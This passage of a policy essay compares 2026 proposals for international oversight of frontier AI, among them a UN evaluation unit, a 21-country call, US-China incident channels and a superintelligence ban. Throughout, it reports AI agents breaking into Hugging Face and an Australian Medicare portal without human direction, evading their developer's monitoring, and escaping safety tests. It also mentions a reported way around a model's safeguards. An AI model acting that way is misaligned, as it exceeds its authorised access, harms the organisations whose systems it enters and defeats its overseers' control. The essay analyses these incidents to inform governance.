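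The other reply is that national rules would continue alongside the international body, which need not weaken them. Australia's experience supports this, because alarm about a security incident led to more national regulation there. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to Australia's parliament that they had been free to decide whether to report AI breaches, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. In November the government announced a national regulator and mandatory reporting, and it plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. However, the announced duties mostly concern the safety and security of models, so they may do little for the groups Afina and Lewis worried about.

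Australia could also get a senior executive to fly in and apologise. A poorer country might have received only an email, and it might not have had staff to read it or a regulator to act on it. The assurance that national rules will continue means little to such a country if it has few of them. An international body could help by passing on reports of incidents, including minor ones, to every affected government. That would stretch a mandate limited to catastrophe, but it would require no power over content, hiring or privacy.

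### Resilience instead of control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, entirely reject the focus on controlling AI development. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and expect it to spread through society over decades. They would put most effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to prevent, withstand and recover from harm wherever it occurs. For example, an email provider can filter out fraudulent messages whichever model wrote them. They also fear that policies meant to stop AI from spreading would concentrate it in a few companies, whose failures would affect everyone.

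If these critics are right, an international inspectorate for frontier developers is at best a secondary measure. The attack on Hugging Face gives their argument some support, because the developer, OpenAI, failed to catch it through its own monitoring, and Hugging Face detected and contained it before OpenAI knew that anything had happened. Hugging Face's defences did not depend on knowing whether the attacker was a criminal, a state or a test that had gone wrong.

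The Medicare breach is less encouraging. Services Australia apparently did not notice the agent in June and might never have learned of the breach without OpenAI. Kwon told the hearing that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites, which is sensible advice, though awkward coming from him. They would have to act fast. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a newly found weakness and now take about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

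Defenders of security verification can accept most of the case for resilience and still want an inspectorate. Software can be repaired in hours and a server restored from a copy, but deaths in an epidemic cannot be reversed. Resilience also works better when victims are warned. Only OpenAI had the records that connected more than 100 organisations with its agents, and many of those organisations may have had no other way to learn of the connection. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore stronger against bans and low compute caps than against a body that investigates incidents and warns people about them.

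### Who would have had the case

Suppose an international body had existed in the summer of 2026, with the United States and Australia as members. The table shows who would have had authority over the two break-ins if the body's mandate had been limited by subject, by threshold or by level. The subject limit uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and the limit by level follows the IAIO plan, under which the body certifies countries.

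| Limit | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The body could examine the cyberattack test. The medical research task would probably be a national matter. | The body for Hugging Face, if anyone told it. Australia for Medicare. | Hugging Face is arguable. Medicare goes to Australia, probably with American help. |
| Threshold | The body for both, if the models were large enough. Otherwise American authorities. | The same | The same, with Australia investigating its own portal |
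| Level | An American regulator, which the body would audit | The American regulator, with Australia responsible for its own portal | The American regulator investigates OpenAI, and the body examines how well it does so. |

Before the break-ins, the body's access to unreleased models would have mattered more than its type of limit, because a treaty that covered models only after release would have missed both cases. To apply the threshold limit, which looks simplest, the body would have needed a FLOP figure for each model, and a comparison with the scale of GPT-5.6 Sol does not provide one. The 2025 draft agreement against superintelligence would have given the clearest answer, since its ban above 10^24 FLOP would almost certainly have made models of this size illegal, along with most of OpenAI's current products.

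Under the certification plan, the body would have depended on an American regulator with power over OpenAI's internal tests. The United States had no general federal framework for AI safety that summer, so it presumably would not have qualified for a certificate. Its certificate might have been in doubt well before July, but that doubt would have helped Hugging Face only if the threat of losing trade had persuaded Congress to act earlier.

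None of these limits would have made much difference during the break-ins, because nobody with authority over OpenAI knew what was happening. OpenAI did not connect the main attack to its agents until a week after the attack ended. It did not record the Medicare breach for nearly eight weeks, and Australia did not hear about that breach for twelve. Hugging Face was the first to handle the July case, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement. A body with continuous monitoring, or one backed by a strict reporting duty, might have acted earlier under any of the three mandates.

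Afterwards, the wording of the subject limit would have mattered. Neither incident is known to have killed anyone or caused anything near $1 billion in damage, so a mandate based on harm already done would have excluded both. California's definition covers foreseeable risks of large-scale harm, including from cyberattacks that a model commits without human oversight. A lawyer could quite easily fit the Hugging Face attack within that definition by arguing, as Amodei did, that a more capable group of agents could have caused a catastrophe.

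The same lawyer would have more trouble with the Medicare incident, although the agent there also broke into a system without human direction. Investigators looking for the cause of either incident would want to see the files on both, because in each case OpenAI had trained the agents and failed to notice what they were doing. A treaty could address this by letting the body request information about minor incidents but use inspections and penalties only for serious risks. That mandate would be broader than the one OpenAI's founders described, but still much narrower than general regulation of AI.

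National authorities might not have filled the gap. HeadTopics reports that the Australian Federal Police opened no investigation into the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime. Australia could repair its own portal and question OpenAI in parliament, but it had no right to inspect the company's records in the United States. Under the certification plan, Australia could at least have complained that the American regulator had not done its job.

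The idea of security verification usually combines severity and cross-border effects, but the incidents also show that the two can occur separately. In the more serious Hugging Face case, an American company's agents attacked another American company. The milder Medicare case crossed a border and affected a government. A body limited to severe risks would have taken the Hugging Face case, while one limited to cross-border harm would have had a better claim to the Medicare case. A body that required both might have taken neither, even though the July attack was the kind of warning it would have needed.

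## Proposals made in 2026 after AI agents broke into outside systems

The UN General Assembly opened in September 2026, soon after the summer's break-ins. That week, 21 countries and the European Commission asked states to consider an international body for frontier AI, the United States rejected the idea, and the United States and China agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. By early December, no government outside the European Union had publicly given an international inspector the right to examine an AI developer.

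### The United Nations

The UN publishes a lot about AI but has no power to check it. Its advisory body on AI discussed an international agency in the 2024 report *Governing AI for Humanity* but did not recommend creating one yet. It thought states might later need an institution with verification and enforcement powers if the risks became more serious.

In July 2026 a newer group, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, released its first assessment. The panel advises governments but does not inspect anyone. In September it warned that safeguards were "unravelling" after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*.

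Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, criticised the UN in July for dealing only with the "demand side" of AI, meaning the technology's effects on the people who receive it. He argued that the UN has no real presence on the "supply side", where companies train, test and release frontier models. Britain and the United States test models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, and Accascina asked why the other 191 UN member states should not have the same assurance.

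An episode in June supports him. After someone reported a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to suspend foreigners' access to them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. Accascina adds that the Commerce Department let Anthropic release its most capable model to about a hundred American institutions while other countries waited. An international tester could at least have told those countries whether the danger justified the order.

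He proposes a small UN evaluation unit, built from resources the UN already has, such as its International Computing Centre. Developers would extend their voluntary agreements with the British and American institutes to include it. The unit would test models, and each government would presumably decide what to do about the results. The unit would be cheap and could start without a treaty. But because it would rely on voluntary agreements, it would be at least as easy to shut out as the British institute was in the autumn.

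Accascina admits that neither the United States nor China seems keen to open its laboratories, but argues that nuclear safeguards looked just as hopeless in 1953, when the United States and the Soviet Union had most of the capability, and that the IAEA existed four years later. He leaves out that the NPT later made safeguards compulsory only for countries without nuclear weapons. An AI body that copied this system would therefore inspect nearly every country except those with the leading laboratories.

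The General Assembly scheduled an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December, to build support for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. Biometric Update describes a division of work that seems to be emerging, in which the UN would coordinate, standards bodies would write technical requirements, national governments would make and enforce the law, and independent evaluators would verify compliance. Verification would then be international only if the evaluators were international, and governments have not settled who would employ them or give them access.

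### The call from 21 countries

The September call went further than anything the UN had proposed. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the call's signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore. They want companies to test frontier models before launch and give qualified outside experts enough access to assess the risks. Governments would coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.

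The signatories also ask UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance, and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. In the earlier plans, a model that crossed a threshold became subject to a licence, an audit or a ban, whereas here it would prompt a meeting of states. Governments should find this easier to accept, because a mistaken measurement would lead only to an unnecessary meeting. Convening states might be too slow, though, since OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra only two days after classing it as Critical.

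The proposed body's mandate is still open. The call is mainly about catastrophic risk, since it concerns frontier models and cites systems that escaped safety tests. But the leaders also want AI to develop in line with international law and without widening the gap between rich and poor countries. They do not assign these aims to the new body, but a negotiator who wanted a narrow mandate would have to keep them out of the text that defines it.

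The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. A body without the United States and China could not inspect most frontier developers, but its members would still have some influence through the European Commission's powers over general-purpose models and through ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines. The signatories could make access to their markets or to ASML's machines conditional on inspections, much as American regulators enforce aviation standards abroad. Doing so would start a serious dispute with Washington, and nothing in the call suggests that the signatories intend to do that.

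### Whether containment is a security matter

An international body set up in response to escaped agents would probably write containment standards early on, to stop models from reaching outside computers during tests. It is not obvious whether these standards would count as security verification or belong with national regulators, because the nuclear field uses the term "containment" in both areas. National regulators license a reactor's containment building, which holds in radioactive material after an accident. IAEA inspectors use "containment and surveillance" to mean the seals and cameras that show whether anyone has moved nuclear material.

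If authority were divided by purpose, as it is for nuclear technology, the July attack would count as an accident and be left to the United States. If authority depended instead on the size of the possible harm, an inspector who checked that a dangerous model had stayed inside a declared test facility would be doing security verification. One who told the developer how to design the facility, train its staff or teach the model to give up on an impossible task would be doing safety regulation, even though the purpose was to prevent a catastrophe.

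A treaty could keep the two apart by specifying only the required result. If Northern Compute, the hypothetical developer, wanted to test whether its new model can attack power grids, the treaty could require it to declare the test and allow no unapproved connection to the outside world. International inspectors would seal and meter the network, and the national regulator would handle everything else, including whether anyone at the company reads the alarms. The weakness is that alarms are of little use if nobody reads them, as OpenAI found out in July.

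Containment also applies to only some of the dangerous cases. The agent that entered the Australian Medicare portal was doing online research, and a developer cannot seal off an agent that needs the internet to do its job. As companies give more work to agents on the open internet, containment standards will cover a smaller share of what the agents do.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want

On 23 September, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke to the UN Security Council. Altman said that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions and that the world would need to cooperate, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. He also said that competition was no excuse for rash decisions and that companies had slowed down by themselves before, according to Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’*.

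In these accounts he is much less specific about institutions than he and his co-founders were in 2023. His company's most definite request in September was for national law, as Reuters reported on 9 September in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). This fits the 2023 post, which put national rules before the international authority. The company may also have been asking for what was possible, because Congress could pass a national law and the White House had no interest in a global regulator.

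Amodei was more concrete. He suggested that states begin with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for three other things:

- evaluation and verification good enough for states to assess frontier models and check one another's commitments
- common global standards for testing whether a model might escape control or help people misuse it
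- a system for notifying countries about serious AI incidents

None of these requests concerns bias, privacy or unlawful content. They are the closest 2026 proposals to the narrow mandate in OpenAI's post, although states could carry them out through separate agreements without a central agency. Anthropic had also proposed a global body, and Hallas (2026), in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, describes the countries' call as an echo of that proposal.

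The ban on biological weapons work would be the easiest of these agreements to sign but probably the hardest to verify. The Biological Weapons Convention already outlaws the weapons but has no inspectorate. Satellites and power meters cannot detect a person asking a model for help with a pathogen. Inspectors could check whether developers' models refuse such requests, but this would achieve little for models that anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards.

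Amodei had already published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. According to the news agency ANI, the essay sets out three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Embedded evaluators could review more than the one week of records to which METR's investigators were limited. Someone who worked at the company all year might have seen the agents' message board in May. But the company would choose the evaluators and could presumably end the arrangement. An international body could make better use of them if a treaty protected their access and let them report to it directly. The body would then audit the evaluators, much as the IAIO would audit national regulators, and companies would have to let few of their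 secrets off their premises.

Altman and Amodei both told the Council that the problem was too big for one company. But Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, said that the AI race "is not a law of nature" and that the companies had chosen it, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. He urged binding international rules in place of self-regulation. If he is right, the absence of a treaty does not excuse a developer that could have slowed down without one. Amodei seems to accept part of this, since he promised that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each system safe.

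### Washington and Beijing

Two security experts published detailed suggestions for the United States and China shortly before Trump and Xi Jinping met in September. Melanie Sisson works at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang at Fudan University in Shanghai. Both take part in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presents their work as an American and a Chinese perspective, so it is not a joint plan.

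According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would bar AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He would also protect energy, finance and healthcare, and set up a military hotline for AI incidents.

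These suggestions cover the military uses that the IAIO plan and the EU's AI Act leave out. Their subject resembles that of arms control, but they are mainly rules of conduct, and an inspector would struggle to verify compliance. Counting chips, for example, can't show whether an officer approved a cyberattack. The hotline matters because the country under attack might have only minutes to work out whether its rival had ordered the attack or lost control of a machine. Jiang also wants both governments to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, because otherwise each could claim to have it while allowing its machines very different amounts of freedom.

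Neither government has formally adopted the recommendations, according to BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation*, but both have since taken steps in the same direction. On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for reporting incidents. The name is misleading, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. The Chinese government's version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it an AI dialogue. A treaty would need to resolve this difference, because a body for all AI and a body for superintelligence would have completely different workloads.

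In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and China were setting up a direct channel to warn each other promptly about serious incidents. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Each country would still test its own models and decide what to do about the results, with no right to check the other's models.

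The channel carries only what the sender chooses to report, so it involves no verification. Before the September meeting, the two governments discussed covering incidents that rise to the level of national security, and each would presumably judge for itself which ones do. A government also cannot report an incident it does not know about. The White House would have had nothing to send during the week it took OpenAI to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. A channel between two countries would also not help a third, such as Australia.

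Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the Chinese state news agency's vaguer account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi spoke of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. Bessent's wording does not specify what makes an operation "major" or how much a human must do to count as "involved", the ambiguity Jiang had warned about.

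Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Belfield had suggested offering China chips in return for verification, but Bessent described no such offer. He said that China was ordering few of the second-tier Nvidia chips it may still buy while it develops its own. If China succeeds in making its own advanced chips, an offer of foreign ones will be worth much less to it, and an international register will have to cover factories that no Western government can influence.

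### National control and a Chinese alternative

The American government objects to international authority over AI but leaves room for cooperation. Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. He promised to encourage the technology and watch it closely through the Department of Justice. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that governments should build their own expertise and institutions and share best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

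The administration's own measures are voluntary. An executive order set up reviews of models before release, which developers may choose to join. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which cannot be enforced in court. According to the Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

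The accord has no international part, but it covers companies' internal controls, which the narrow international proposals tend to leave out. Better controls might have got the warnings of May and June to someone at OpenAI who understood them. An outside auditor could check these controls more cheaply than a foreign inspector and without any argument about sovereignty. But an auditor under a voluntary accord can do little when a company disagrees, and other countries have no way to confirm that the audit took place.

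Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University in Saudi Arabia has proposed a firmer national system. In a November 2026 paper summarised by Biometric Update, he argues that releasing a sufficiently capable model changes the threat to everyone before any crime has occurred. A developer would confidentially notify a regulator, assess and reduce the risk, and limit who could use the most dangerous functions. These duties would apply only where a model had serious cyber capability and there was a foreseeable way for it to cause harm, so the plan stops short of licensing. A national regulator with this job would have a remit almost as narrow as those of the proposed international bodies, and it could send reports to such a body if states ever created one.

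China told the Security Council that it wanted stronger regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. It has also started the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that members at its first summit, in Beijing, discussed affordable access to models and computing power. WAICO is closer to Ho and colleagues' idea of a body that widens access than to an inspectorate. Iran used the summit to propose a department for AI ethics and to raise the military use of AI, and some other members welcomed the ethics proposal. This is a small example of how quickly states bring new subjects to an international body whose mandate does not exclude them.

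### Opponents who want a ban, and one who expects nothing

Miotti, who proposed the MAGIC consortium in 2023, thinks that tests and warnings fall far short of what is needed. In a June 2026 essay for Persuasion, an online magazine, he calls for an international ban on developing superintelligence. The United States would adopt the ban at home and then seek an agreement based on "trust but verify". Each member would prevent superintelligence within its borders and respond to violations elsewhere with export controls, sanctions or shared intelligence. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), published in September on the day of the Security Council meeting, Miotti urges governments not to wait for "another warning shot".

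Verification would rely on tracking the supply of chips and the size of data centres. Miotti points out that the Federation of American Scientists used freely available satellite images to map the construction of a large AI data centre in the United Arab Emirates. This is good evidence that sites of that size can be detected, but not that smaller ones can be if a government conceals them.

He also acknowledges that better algorithms and smaller chips may make such monitoring impossible within a few years, and he treats this as a reason to hurry. It is equally a reason to doubt that a ban would last for decades without research restrictions like those in the November 2025 draft agreement.

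Miotti's ban covers the narrowest subject of the proposals made in 2026, and it would leave Fairhire's hiring software entirely to national law. He has some political support. More than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have warned of the danger of extinction and called for binding limits. In 2025, people as far apart politically as Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, backed a prohibition. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has backed one.

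Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, another campaigning organisation, wants countries to act without waiting for a treaty. Each country would license AI systems before development as well as before release, hold executives criminally liable for significant harm, and halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that improves itself. Companies that failed to meet basic safety requirements would lose access to the country's market. The proposal is similar to the IAIO plan but does without the IAIO. Countries with large markets could adopt it immediately, but a small country would have to judge frontier models with few experts and no right to inspect them.

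Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, doubts that any of this can lead to an IAEA for AI. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), he says that calls for a comprehensive ban are politically understandable but that a ban is "practically impossible" to verify with present technology, because advanced projects may be secret, AI has huge numbers of users, and the same software serves civilian and military purposes. The software also spreads quickly and can be built into many other systems.

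Most of these reasons apply to finished models, so they would count heavily against a body that tried to follow every copy of a dangerous model, but much less against one that checked a few hundred large data centres. Secrecy is the reason that applies to both. Kozyulin's word "impossible" is too strong for checking declared sites, but about right for finding a site that a careful state has hidden.

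### In force and proposed

Washington and Beijing have agreed only on measures that leave the checking to national governments or companies, and the plans that include international checks are still proposals.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What an international party would check | What stays national |
|---|---|---|---|
| American reviews before release | In force, voluntary | Nothing | Testing and any decision about release |
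| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Nothing | Controls and audits within companies |
| US-China incident channel | Agreed in September, still being set up in November | Nothing; each side reports what it chooses | Detecting, investigating and preventing incidents |
| US-China understanding on military AI | Announced by Bessent in November | Nothing | Each side's definition of human involvement |
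| Body suggested by 21 countries | Proposed | Compliance with standards that states have yet to write | Most lawmaking and enforcement |
| UN evaluation unit | Proposed by Accascina | Models that developers submit voluntarily | Decisions about release |
| Ban on superintelligence | Proposed by Miotti and others | Chips and large data centres | Preventing forbidden projects at home |

Britain, which did not sign the September call, may have the next good opportunity to start negotiations on one of the proposals. It takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he wants to use it to broker a global agreement on AI. The G20 includes the United States and China, the two governments an agreement would need, though one of them has just refused to accept a global regulator.
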